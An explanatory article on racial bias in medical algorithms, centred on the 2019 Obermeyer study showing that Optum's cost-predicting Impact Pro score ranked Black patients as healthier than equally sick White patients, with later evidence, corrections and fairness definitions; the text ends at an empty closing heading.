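# Racial bias in medical algorithms: the 2019 Nature report, the evidence since, and the dispute over corrections

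## What Nature reported in 2019, and how health risk scores work

Racial bias in medical algorithms occurs when a formula or computer program used in health care gives systematically worse results for patients of one racial group than for equally sick patients of another. Medical algorithms include the equation a laboratory uses to turn a blood test into a measure of kidney function, software that examines a photograph of a mole, chatbots that suggest diagnoses, and programs that rank a hospital's patients by the care they will need. A ranking program brought the subject to wide public attention in October 2019.

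That month the journal Nature ran a two-page news report, Heidi Ledford's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), and updated it online on 26 October. Ledford opened by reporting that an algorithm widely used in US hospitals had been "systematically discriminating against black people". The subtitle referred to "rampant racism" in the software and to ways of correcting it. Statewatch, a European civil liberties group, reprinted the headline, subtitle and opening sentence in its news digest. Ledford also quoted outside commentators, including the epidemiologist Milena Gianfrancesco, who is mentioned in Robophilosophy's blog post *Health Care Prediction Algorithm Biased against Black People*.

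The research appeared in another journal, Science. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, because the program predicted medical costs and the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same illnesses. They did not name the product, but press reports soon identified it as Impact Pro, sold to hospitals by Optum, a division of the insurance and health services company UnitedHealth Group. "Racism" is a strong word for what they found, since the program received no information about anyone's race and the bias came from the choice to predict costs.

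### From insurance claims to a place in the programme

A care management programme coordinates care for patients with complex illness and gives them extra help. Massive Science's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?*, a 2020 story first published in the magazine Undark, lists home visits by a nurse, quicker primary care appointments and automatic prescription refills among the benefits. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals have to choose who gets in. Hospitals also have a financial reason to choose well. GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, a reprint of a Minneapolis Star Tribune story, describes newer contracts in which insurers pass some of the financial risk for the cost and quality of care to hospitals and doctors. Under these contracts, a patient who ends up in intensive care because they didn't get a check-up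 costs the hospital money.

Ideally the hospital would pick the patients whom the programme would help most. That is hard to know, because no one can observe how the same patient would fare both with the programme and without it. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. As Obermeyer and colleagues explain, this assumption turns a question about cause and effect into one of pure prediction, which software can do. The assumption is plausible but not certain, since some patients may be too ill for a nurse's visits to change much, and some healthier ones might avoid a medical crisis with a little help.

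At the hospital in the study, software used a year of each patient's insurance claims to calculate a risk score, which predicted the patient's medical spending in the following year. The claims gave the patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. When the programme opened for enrolment, the hospital ranked its patients by score. The software automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the primary care doctor some background from the patient's records and asked whether the programme would help.

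Of every 1,000 patients, about 30 would fall in the automatic band, 420 would be referred to their doctors for consideration, and 550 would prompt no action. Automatic identification did not guarantee a place. Enrolled patients made up only 1.3% of the study's observations, less than half the share in the automatic band, because enrollment also depended on doctors' decisions and eligibility rules. Eligibility depended on which practice a patient attended, whether the patient lived in a nursing home, and whether the patient's insurance had been continuous.

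Five terms from this process recur in the literature on bias.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A piece of information the program receives about a patient | A diabetes diagnosis on last year's insurance claim |
| Label | The outcome developers train an algorithm to predict | Total medical spending next year |
| Proxy | A measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters | Spending, in place of health need |
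| Threshold | A score at which the hospital starts to handle patients differently | The 97th percentile, for automatic identification |
| Calibration by race | Patients with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their race | Black and White patients at the 80th percentile both go on to cost $9,000 on average (an invented figure) |

Calibration is the least intuitive of these. Write R for the score, Y for the outcome and E for an average. A score is calibrated for Black and White patients when

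E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

at every value of R. In words: take all the patients with a given score, split them by race, and the two averages of Y should match. The answer depends on what Y is. A score can pass this test when Y is next year's cost and fail it when Y is the number of chronic illnesses, and Obermeyer and colleagues found exactly that combination in Impact Pro. Calibration is also only one of several definitions of fairness, and a score often cannot satisfy all of them at once.

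Sources disagree about whether Impact Pro counts as artificial intelligence. In Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, Cynthia Burghard, an analyst at the research firm IDC Health Insights, called it a rules-based system and not AI. Obermeyer and colleagues, however, describe a model fitted to a national set of training data. The distinction makes little difference to patients, since either kind of program would predict costs that the hospital would use to rank them.

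### What "race" means in these records

Obermeyer and colleagues used the race that patients reported to the hospital. They counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, even if that person also gave another race. They put other patients who gave a race or ethnicity other than White, such as Hispanic, into separate groups, and counted everyone else as White. The researchers acknowledge that this method makes it impossible to study people with more than one racial or ethnic identity.

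The categories are American social classifications that correlate only loosely with ancestry. The same category can include a woman whose parents emigrated from Ethiopia, a man whose family has lived in Georgia since the eighteenth century, and the child of one Black and one White parent. So when average blood pressure differs between two groups, the causes may include income, housing, stress, the quality of medical treatment and inherited traits, and knowing the category isn't enough to tell which.

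Some clinical tools use race as an input. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from a US health policy research organisation, describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have moved away from them. But leaving race out does not guarantee equal treatment. The NYCLU, New York's civil liberties union, noted in its commentary that Impact Pro ignored race when it looked for patients, yet its results were still heavily biased against Black people. Insurance claims reflect a person's income, neighbourhood and access to doctors, all of which vary with race in the United States.

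Most of the evidence on medical algorithms compares Black Americans with White Americans. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, relies mainly on research into anti-Black bias because the evidence there is deepest, and identifies gaps for other groups. History is part of the reason for this focus, and Obermeyer and colleagues cite the "social and historical interest" of the comparison. Small sample sizes are probably another reason. If a hospital had 600 patients from a smaller group and they scored like everyone else, about 18 would be in the top 3% of scores, too few to compare average health reliably. Findings about Black patients may or may not hold for Hispanic, Asian or Native American patients. A group that uses less care for a different reason, such as language or immigration status, could face a similar problem on a different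 scale.

### How many people are "millions"?

According to Ledford's headline, the bias affected millions of Black people. The study itself used 2013 to 2015 data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. In their abstract, Obermeyer and colleagues described an algorithm "affecting millions of patients", meaning patients of every race.

Coverage of the study often cites two much larger figures. The researchers put the reach of this one product at about 70 million people. The industry estimates that commercial risk-prediction tools as a class are applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Impact Pro is one of the largest of these tools. Massive Science lists 3M Health Information Systems, Verisk Health, some universities and the federal agency that runs Medicare as makers of similar products. Scientific American's *Racial Bias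 Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* raised the industry estimate slightly, from the study's "roughly" 200 million to "more than 200 million".

None of these figures is a count of Black patients who went without care they should have had. Black patients accounted for about 12% of the records in the study. If the same is true of the 70 million, Impact Pro scored roughly 8 million Black people, and the headline is fair as long as "affected" means "ranked by a program with this bias".

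The number of people who lost a chance at a place in a care management programme is smaller. The top 3% of 70 million people is 2.1 million. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of that band at their hospital from 17.7% to 46.5%. Applied to 2.1 million people, that difference would move about 600,000 Black patients above the line. This crude figure assumes that every customer used the software to fill a care management programme, set the same cut-off and served a similar mix of patients. The number of places actually lost was probably lower, because many people in the top band never enrolled and some Black patients below it got in through their doctors. Hundreds of thousands is therefore a more defensible guess than millions, but it is still a guess. It also doesn't measure harm, because the study did not estimate how much worse anyone fared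 without a place.

There is better evidence that the bias extended beyond one hospital. After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. Nobody has repeated the analysis for the whole class of tools behind the 200 million figure. The argument for extending the finding to those tools is that the industry commonly predicts cost.

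### Optum's reply and the New York letter

Optum responded at once, in a statement that Morse printed in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, an article for a health finance publication. The company thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost", but called both the hospital's use of the model and the researchers' conclusions "misleading". Optum argued that the cost model was only one of many pieces of information meant to be used in selecting patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

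Optum was right about cost, and Obermeyer has never disputed it. Its argument about doctors is weaker. Doctors at the study hospital had a say in enrolment, but the researchers found that the doctors' decisions corrected only a small part of the bias. Doctors also get no prompt about patients who score below the 55th percentile.

By 2020 Optum had hardened its position. Its spokesperson Tyler Mason told Undark that the study "grossly mischaracterized" the algorithm based on one health system's "incorrect use", which went against every recommended use of the tool. He said the tool was meant to model future costs, not to help doctors make decisions about care. That is hard to reconcile with Optum's 2019 statement, which described the same cost model as one of the elements intended for choosing patients for clinical programmes. Perhaps Mason meant that the hospital had relied too heavily on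 the score. Even so, Optum had by then reproduced the study's result on its own data and begun working with the researchers on a fix.

Everybody knew that the program predicted cost, Obermeyer wrote to Undark, and yet "everyone was very obviously using it to predict risk". In Obermeyer's view, developers, hospitals, insurers and researchers had all made the same mistake, not just a single hospital. Burghard had put the question more neutrally to Fierce Healthcare in 2019, asking whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. Burghard noted that the study covered one medical centre and that good practice calls for more information than cost alone, and thought hospitals would be overreacting if they gave up such tools. The two explanations are compatible, because a cost forecast is harmless when used for budgeting but causes harm when a hospital treats it as a measure of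 who is sick.

On 25 October 2019, a day after the study appeared online, Linda Lacewell, who headed New York's Department of Financial Services, and Howard Zucker, the state health commissioner, wrote to David Wichmann, UnitedHealth's chief executive. GovTech reported that they told the company to investigate immediately and either show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. The demand also covered any other data analytics program with the same problem. They called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019) quotes them more broadly forbidding UnitedHealth, and every other company in health care or insurance, to make, use or promote any algorithm with "a discriminatory effect". Under that standard, Optum would not be able to defend the algorithm by arguing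 that it predicted costs accurately, because the test is what happens to patients.

The outcome of the inquiry is unclear. The NYCLU described it as under way, and Undark's 2020 story says the two departments had announced investigations but gives no result. In July 2024 the Department of Financial Services adopted guidance on insurers' use of AI, according to a law firm's summary, Willkie's *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (2024). The guidance deals with whom an insurer covers and what it charges (underwriting and pricing), not with choosing patients for extra nursing, so it does not settle whether Impact Pro broke New York law.

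## Predicting cost in place of need: the 2019 study

Researchers who suspect a commercial algorithm of bias usually have to test it from outside, because companies keep the workings of their products secret. But Obermeyer and colleagues had the insurance claims that went into Impact Pro, the risk scores that came out, the label the software predicted, and medical records of what happened to the patients afterwards. This let them show both that the scores were biased and why.

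Everyone in their sample had insurance, 71.2% through commercial plans and 28.8% through Medicare, the federal programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. The data covered 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. A patient-year is one patient followed for one calendar year. The two groups differed in health and in the care they used.

| Average per patient-year | White patients | Black patients |
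|---|---|---|
| Age | 51.3 | 48.6 |
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Share with high blood pressure | 29% | 44% |
| Share with uncomplicated diabetes | 8% | 22% |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Medical costs | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Risk score (percentile) | 50 | 52 |

Black patients were almost three years younger and had 58% more chronic illnesses, yet their care cost only 12% more. Their average risk score was two percentile points higher, much closer to the difference in cost than to the difference in health.

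### Sicker at the same score

The central test compared how many active chronic illnesses Black and White patients with the same score had in the year the score was supposed to forecast. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3% that is very unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001). Black patients were also sicker at lower scores, including around the 55th percentile, the cut-off for referral to a doctor.

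A simple count of conditions gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6% difference in death rates and the HbA1c gap a 30% difference. Both percentages are extrapolations, because the researchers did not compare deaths at the hospital itself.

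The programme might have distorted these comparisons by improving the health of the people in it. The researchers ran several checks for this and ruled out a large effect.

### How an accurate forecast ranks equally ill patients unequally

When the researchers compared costs instead of health, they found almost no bias. At the median score, Black patients' care later cost $5,147 and White patients' care $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the software only against costs would therefore have judged it fair.

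The bias arises because the link between illness and cost differs by race. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients. When the researchers held the specific illnesses constant, the gap was $1,144.

Suppose two 60-year-old women, Carol and Denise, both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and heart failure of equal severity. Carol, who is White, drives to her appointments and sees a kidney specialist and a cardiologist several times a year. Denise, who is Black, loses a day's pay and takes two buses whenever she sees a doctor, so she skips the specialists and goes to the emergency department when her symptoms get bad. The software receives both women's insurance claims, which list every visit, procedure and bill but not race. It predicts that Carol's care will cost $41,000 next year and Denise's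 $39,199, and both forecasts turn out to be exactly right.

If the 97th percentile falls at $40,000, the software automatically identifies Carol for the programme and leaves Denise's place up to her doctor. Denise would have to become sick enough to run up another $801 in bills before the software identified her too. The example is invented except for the $1,801 gap, which is an average over all patients and may be larger or smaller among the very sick.

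The same reasoning works in general. Let H stand for how ill a patient is. Suppose a White patient's care costs f(H) a year, where f rises with illness, and an equally ill Black patient's care costs f(H) − d, where d is the spending gap. If the software forecasts costs perfectly, a Black and a White patient get the same score only when

f(H of the Black patient) − d = f(H of the White patient).

So the Black patient must be sicker. Better forecasting doesn't help, because the gap d is part of the real costs that the software is designed to predict. The researchers write that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health". They call the general problem label choice bias, because the label departs from the real goal by different amounts in different groups.

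Obermeyer and colleagues offer two kinds of explanation for why the hospital spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, even though all of them had insurance. Poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, because of transport, childcare and inflexible jobs, and Black patients are more likely to be poor. Race can also matter directly, through discrimination or a lack of trust. They cite an experiment that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors and found that patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black. The bills at the study hospital fit both explanations, since Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The study cannot show how much of the $1,801 difference is due to each.

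Unequal spending may not explain the whole difference in illness. Cost is an imprecise measure of health, and Black patients at this hospital were sicker on average. So among patients with the same predicted cost, Black patients would probably have been somewhat sicker even if everyone had received the same care for the same illness. Similarly, a cough is more likely to mean flu in January than in July because flu is more common in winter. Whatever the cause, predicted cost is the wrong measure for finding the sickest patients.

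### 46.5%, 26.7% and 84%

News coverage and later papers often run together three of the study's results, which answer different questions.

The study's best-known figure, the rise in the Black share of the top band from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced a White patient above the cutoff for that band with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the next two candidates were equally ill. No hospital could do this, because the swaps depend on illnesses that patients turned out to have over the following year. The swaps also run in only one direction, so a very sick White patient below the cutoff never gets in. The 46.5% figure therefore measures how unfair the cutoff was to Black patients, and it almost certainly overstates the Black share that a hospital would get by ranking everyone by health.

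A more realistic estimate comes from an experiment in which the researchers built three new algorithms. They trained each on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the remaining third. All three used the same method and left out race, but each predicted a different label: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The researchers then compared the Black share of the top 3% under each label. In symbols, they tested whether

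p(Black | R > t) = p(Black | R′ > t),

where R and R′ are the scores from two labels and t is the cut-off.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

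Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the top 3%, from 14.1% to 26.7%. If the share rose by the same amount among the top 3% of the 70 million people whom Impact Pro screens, about 265,000 more Black patients would be included, less than half of the roughly 600,000 implied by the simulation's figures.

The hospital would give up little by using the chronic conditions algorithm. It captured a smaller share of total costs than the total costs algorithm did, but almost the same share of avoidable costs, the ones a care management programme might reduce (18.2% against 18.7%). According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital interested only in money would therefore do better with the avoidable costs label than with total costs,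 and would also enrol more Black patients.

The 84% figure comes from the developer's own national data, in which Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the software's inputs and training process but replacing the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This change cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The journal printed a summary with the study saying that dropping cost as a proxy "eliminates" the bias. That is too strong, because about 16% of the excess remained. An 84% cut in excess illness also does not mean an 84% change in who gets a place.

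Relabelling is an attractive remedy because it needs no new statistical technique and no information about race. But choosing the new label is hard, because health has many dimensions that no single number captures. Cost is a popular label because it is already in every insurance claim. Obermeyer and colleagues described their index as a first step and planned to work with the developer, unpaid, on a better one for a future version. Other ways of correcting a biased score have different drawbacks, which are discussed in a later section.

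### Did the doctors do better?

The computer scientist Rayid Ghani has argued that algorithms must be compared with biased humans, not only with an ideal of fairness. A biased score could still be an improvement if doctors choosing without it would be more biased.

The study has some evidence on this, because doctors at the hospital had a say in who joined the programme. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The researchers compared this with several ways of filling the same number of places:

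| How the places were filled | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The researchers' conclusion that doctors undo a small part of the software's bias may overstate the doctors' effect. The difference between actual enrolment and a random draw is less than one percentage point and could easily be chance (P = 0.83). Although doctors had the patients' records, the people who enrolled had less than half as much chronic illness as the group that an algorithm trained on health would have picked.

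This isn't quite the comparison Ghani asked for, because the doctors were responding to Impact Pro's scores and nobody knows whom they would have chosen without the software. Enrolment also depended on eligibility rules and on other factors the researchers could not observe. Some doctors may have passed over very sick patients because they thought the programme would help them little. Still, the results show that asking a doctor to review a biased score is a weak safeguard, and that a better label would have reduced the bias much more.

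### Is a count of diagnoses a fair measure of need?

The case against cost-based scores depends on four premises:

1. The number of active chronic conditions is a fair measure of a patient's need.
2. The patients with the greatest need gain the most from care management.
3. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on White patients with the same need.
4. Software that predicts cost carries this spending gap into its ranking.

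If all four are true, a hospital that ranks patients by predicted cost gives places to White patients who will gain less than the Black patients it leaves out.

Counting diagnosed conditions misses some illness among people with poor access to care, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Black patients at the hospital had more recorded illness than White patients even though they had fewer outpatient visits, and so fewer routine chances to receive a diagnosis. If they also had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap in health would be even wider than 4.8 conditions against 3.8, which would strengthen the finding of bias.

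Unrecorded illness is a more serious problem for the remedy, because an algorithm trained to predict recorded conditions will overlook people whose conditions nobody has recorded, and some of the old bias will return with the new label. Obermeyer discussed better measures in a 2023 Commonwealth Fund podcast interview, *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*. One is to train on test results among people who had the test, such as blood pressure readings taken by a nurse. This captures how sick patients are rather than how much care they received, although it still leaves out people who never came in. Training algorithms to predict health instead of cost is a large improvement, but it can't fully correct for unequal access to care.

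### Do the sickest patients benefit most?

Hospitals assume that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care, and Obermeyer and colleagues follow them in treating illness as the right basis for choosing patients. Autor (2025) calls this the "key assumption" of the approach in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a set of MIT economics lecture slides.

The best test of it comes from Camden, New Jersey, one of the poorest cities in the United States. The Camden Coalition, a local health care group, ran a well-known programme for people who kept returning to hospital. Nurses, social workers and health workers visited them at home after discharge, went with them to appointments, and helped them manage their medicines and apply for benefits. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reported a trial that randomly assigned 800 of these patients to either the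 programme or ordinary care. All of them had at least two chronic conditions and a recent earlier hospital stay, and most had serious social problems.

The programme had no detectable effect on readmissions. Within 180 days, 62.3% of its patients and 61.7% of the control group were back in hospital. Among patients in the programme, the chance of a hospital admission fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrolment and the six months after, but it fell by about as much in the control group, as Finkelstein told MIT News. Without that comparison, the programme would have looked very successful. People who enter a programme when they are at their worst tend to improve anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

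The trial could rule out a drop in readmissions of more than about six percentage points, but not a smaller one. Staff met their target of a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven for only 28% of patients, often because patients had no telephone or stable housing. Other care programmes were also starting up in Camden, so the control group may have received similar help. Even so, the result is evidence against equating need with benefit. Finkelstein and colleagues note that similar programmes for less complicated patients had cut readmissions by 15% to 45% in randomised trials, so a few months of nursing visits may not help the patients in greatest need.

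A later analysis of the same trial, *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023), found signs of benefit in one group. It estimated how likely each patient was to take part fully, using only information from before random assignment. Among the fifth of patients most likely to take part, 19.0% of those in the programme returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 31.2% of the control group. The difference at 180 days, 53.2% against 66.2%, could still be due to chance. This evidence is fairly thin because the group had only 156 people, the researchers looked at many subgroups and time periods, and several of them worked for the Camden Coalition.

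That group had more kidney and lung disease than the full trial population, but fewer recent hospital admissions (2.0 on average, against 2.7). This fits the view that chronic illness is a better guide than heavy hospital use. The group was also 45% Black, compared with 55% of the full trial. A hospital in Camden that chose patients by their likelihood of taking part would therefore have enrolled a group with a smaller share of Black patients, so a label based on expected benefit would also need to be checked for bias.

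This weakens the claim that Black patients lost a great deal of health by missing a place in the programme. It does not justify using cost as the label, because high predicted cost is no better than illness as a sign that a patient will benefit. The gap of 4.8 to 3.8 shows that the hospital failed to rank patients by illness as it meant to. How much that failure hurt people depends on how well the programme worked, and for whom.

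### Does predicting cost always produce the bias?

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a test of two cost-predicting models sold by the actuarial firm Milliman. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020), who worked at the firm, used the models to score Medicare patients on their 2016 claims and counted each person's chronic conditions in 2017. Because Black beneficiaries were six years younger on average, Rode and Leida compared all 135,247 of them with an equal number of White beneficiaries of similar ages.

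Rode and Leida found no gap. In the top 3% of scores from the machine learning model, White patients had 21.7 chronic conditions and Black patients had 21.5. These counts are much higher than at the study hospital because Medicare patients are older or disabled, and because Milliman's method counts conditions differently. When Rode and Leida redrew the sample 10,000 times, the difference never exceeded 5% in either direction. Milliman had not used these data to build the models, which makes the test more credible.

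Their figures also suggest a reason. In the matched sample, Black and White beneficiaries had almost the same number of recorded conditions, 9.4 and 9.3, but care cost $978 a month for Black beneficiaries and $915 for White beneficiaries. The spending gap that caused the bias at the study hospital was absent, or even reversed, so a cost forecast would have had no such gap to reproduce.

Two features of the test could have hidden a bias. Rode and Leida had no laboratory results, and they acknowledge that their method cannot detect illnesses that no doctor recorded. They also left out people who had end-stage kidney disease in 2016, and kidney failure was more than twice as common among Black patients at Obermeyer's hospital. So the result is good evidence that these two models treat Medicare patients with the same recorded illnesses alike, but weaker evidence that they treat equally sick patients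 alike.

Rode and Leida offer a different explanation for the result: their models do not use a patient's past costs as an input and make little use of procedure codes. Impact Pro used both. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, provide some support for this. They trained two models to predict future cost, using the artificial data that Obermeyer's team had released, which imitate the real records without exposing any patient. The first model used all the available information, including current health, past costs, and demographic details such as race. The second used only current health. The second model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year, at every programme size, and it also enrolled more Black patients.

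It seems odd that throwing away information should help. Consider two patients with the same illnesses, one of whom had much larger bills last year. The larger bills are a good sign of larger bills next year, but they may only mean that the patient has better access to specialists. Let Y be true need, Y′ the proxy, Z the extra input and X everything else the model uses. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving out Z gives better predictions of Y when, on average,

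Cov(Y, Z | X) is zero or has the opposite sign to Cov(Y′, Z | X),

as long as the model's prediction changes with Z in a straight line. In words, an input does damage if it helps to predict cost but is unrelated to need, or points the wrong way, once the model knows the patient's illnesses. Because they removed past costs and demographic details together, their experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

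The relationship between illness and spending also varies by place and age group. *Racial differences in healthcare expenditures for prevalent multimorbidity combinations in the USA*, a 2023 study of patients with several illnesses, found no consistent link between illness and cost across racial groups. It estimated that charges were lower for White patients than for Black patients at ages 45 to 64, but higher over 65. Charges are what hospitals bill, which can be far more than anyone pays, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Obermeyer's or Milliman's. But they are another reason to doubt that the $1,801 gap holds throughout American medicine.

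Black patients can also be sicker than White patients at the same score when the score has nothing to do with cost. *Assessment of a Clinical Trial–Derived Survival Model*, a 2021 test of a score that predicts survival with advanced prostate cancer, found that Black patients needed more coexisting illness and higher levels of PSA, a blood marker for the disease, to get the same risk score as White patients. One possible cause is training data that don't represent the patients a model will be used on. A gap in health at equal scores is therefore not enough to show that the label is at fault. Obermeyer and colleagues had stronger evidence, because they also found the spending gap and then reduced the bias by changing the label.

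The study is famous but has had little independent replication. The developer confirmed the result in far more patients, but for the same product. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reanalysed data derived from the same hospital. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared the same three labels in health care claims, but mainly to show that a new method, AEquity, could pick out the least biased label from only 1,024 patients. In the Commonwealth Fund interview, Obermeyer described checking similar algorithms for several health insurers and government programmes, and said that those predicting costs "were all biased". That would be the broadest confirmation so far, but Obermeyer gave no names or numbers, and organisations that came forward because they were worried may not be typical.

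The most defensible conclusion is that training an algorithm to predict cost produces this bias wherever Black patients have lower medical costs than equally ill white patients, and that using past costs as inputs probably makes it worse. Both conditions held at the study hospital. Other hospitals would have to check their own data, for which they would need little more than each patient's risk score, number of illnesses and race.

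### Cost-based scores since 2019

Predicting cost was standard in the industry when the study appeared. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a 2016 Society of Actuaries evaluation that judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Developers who wanted to rank well in such comparisons had a strong incentive to keep predicting it.

By Obermeyer's account, the practice was still widespread in 2023. In the Commonwealth Fund interview, he estimated that algorithms working like Impact Pro screened 150 million people a year, and added that the 2019 remedy had worked, or should work, for the other organisations that asked for help. Opening a February 2024 hearing at which Obermeyer was a witness, the US senator Ron Wyden (2024) cited the Optum tool in a statement about "clear, glaring examples" of AI developed with data that perpetuate racial bias. In KFF's podcast episode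 *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (23 June 2026), Obermeyer discussed how far the industry has come since the study. According to KFF's summary of the episode, the context around data determines whether AI is useful and fair. The summary gives no figure for how many hospitals still rank patients by cost, and nobody appears to have published one.

Some use of cost-based scores is certain to continue. Rode and Leida point out that government programmes and insurers use risk scores to set payments, and that a hospital that already has such a score may be tempted to use it to choose patients too.

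Labels with a similar weakness are common outside care management. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four well-known models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. All four predict hospital use, which depends on insurance, access and willingness to seek care as well as on illness. The review found no validation study of any of the four that compared results for Black and White patients. It assessed the potential for bias but did not measure actual bias, so the models may be fair.

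Hospitals and insurers often don't know the answer for their own software. Most of the organisations Obermeyer worked with had no list of the algorithms they used and nobody in charge of them. Obermeyer advised them to make a list, check how well each algorithm did its intended job for each group of patients, and put someone in charge. Obermeyer recalled that they all said this sounded like a lot of work.

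## Ways to define and detect racial bias in a score

Obermeyer and colleagues judged Impact Pro biased because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They could instead have compared the share of each group that the software flagged, or the share of sick patients in each group that it missed. Researchers use all of these comparisons, and the results often conflict.

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means a patient has the condition or will develop it, and Y = 0 means neither is true. R is the risk score, and D = 1 means the hospital flags the patient because R is above a threshold. P is probability, and a vertical bar means "among".

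### Three tests and the ideas behind them

The simplest test compares decision rates. A hospital passes if it flags the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | Black) = P(D = 1 | White)

Statistical parity requires a score to flag the same share of each group, so that each gets its share of whatever a flag brings. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this test well suited to jobs and admissions. It suits medicine less well because it ignores who is ill. If kidney disease is twice as common in one group as in another, sending the same share of each to a specialist will leave a larger share of the sick people in the first group without one.

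Equal error rates take illness into account. This test has two parts, one for the false negative rate and one for the false positive rate:

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, Black) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, White)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, Black) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, White)

One definition of fairness is that people in the same condition should be treated the same. A man with undetected heart failure should have the same chance of being flagged whatever his race, and a healthy man should have the same chance of not being flagged. The denominators of these rates are worth checking, because *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes both as shares of the whole racial group rather than of its ill or healthy members, which can give very different numbers.

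Calibration by race compares patients with the same score, as the 2019 study did. For a yes-or-no outcome, the condition at every score r becomes

P(Y = 1 | R = r, Black) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, White)

One test for racial bias is whether a score means the same thing for patients of every race. If a score of 0.3 went with a 30% chance of illness for White patients and a 45% chance for Black patients, a doctor who knew this would have a reason to treat patients with the same score differently by race. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) makes this argument for a stricter version of the test, in which 0.3 must also mean a 30% chance in both groups. A related test, predictive parity, compares the share of flagged patients in each group who turn out to be ill, called the positive predictive value (PPV).

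Calibration alone is a weak guarantee. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that scores loan applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and White applicants from the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated by race, yet the bank turns down creditworthy Black applicants who live in poor areas. Even a score that ranked everyone backwards would satisfy the formula above.

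None of these tests can show whether a hospital treated a particular patient unfairly. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) explains that researchers compare groups because departures from what each person should receive under a theory of justice are easier to detect as a pattern across groups than in individual cases. On this account, the right test depends on what patients are owed, which statistics can't determine.

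### Why the tests conflict

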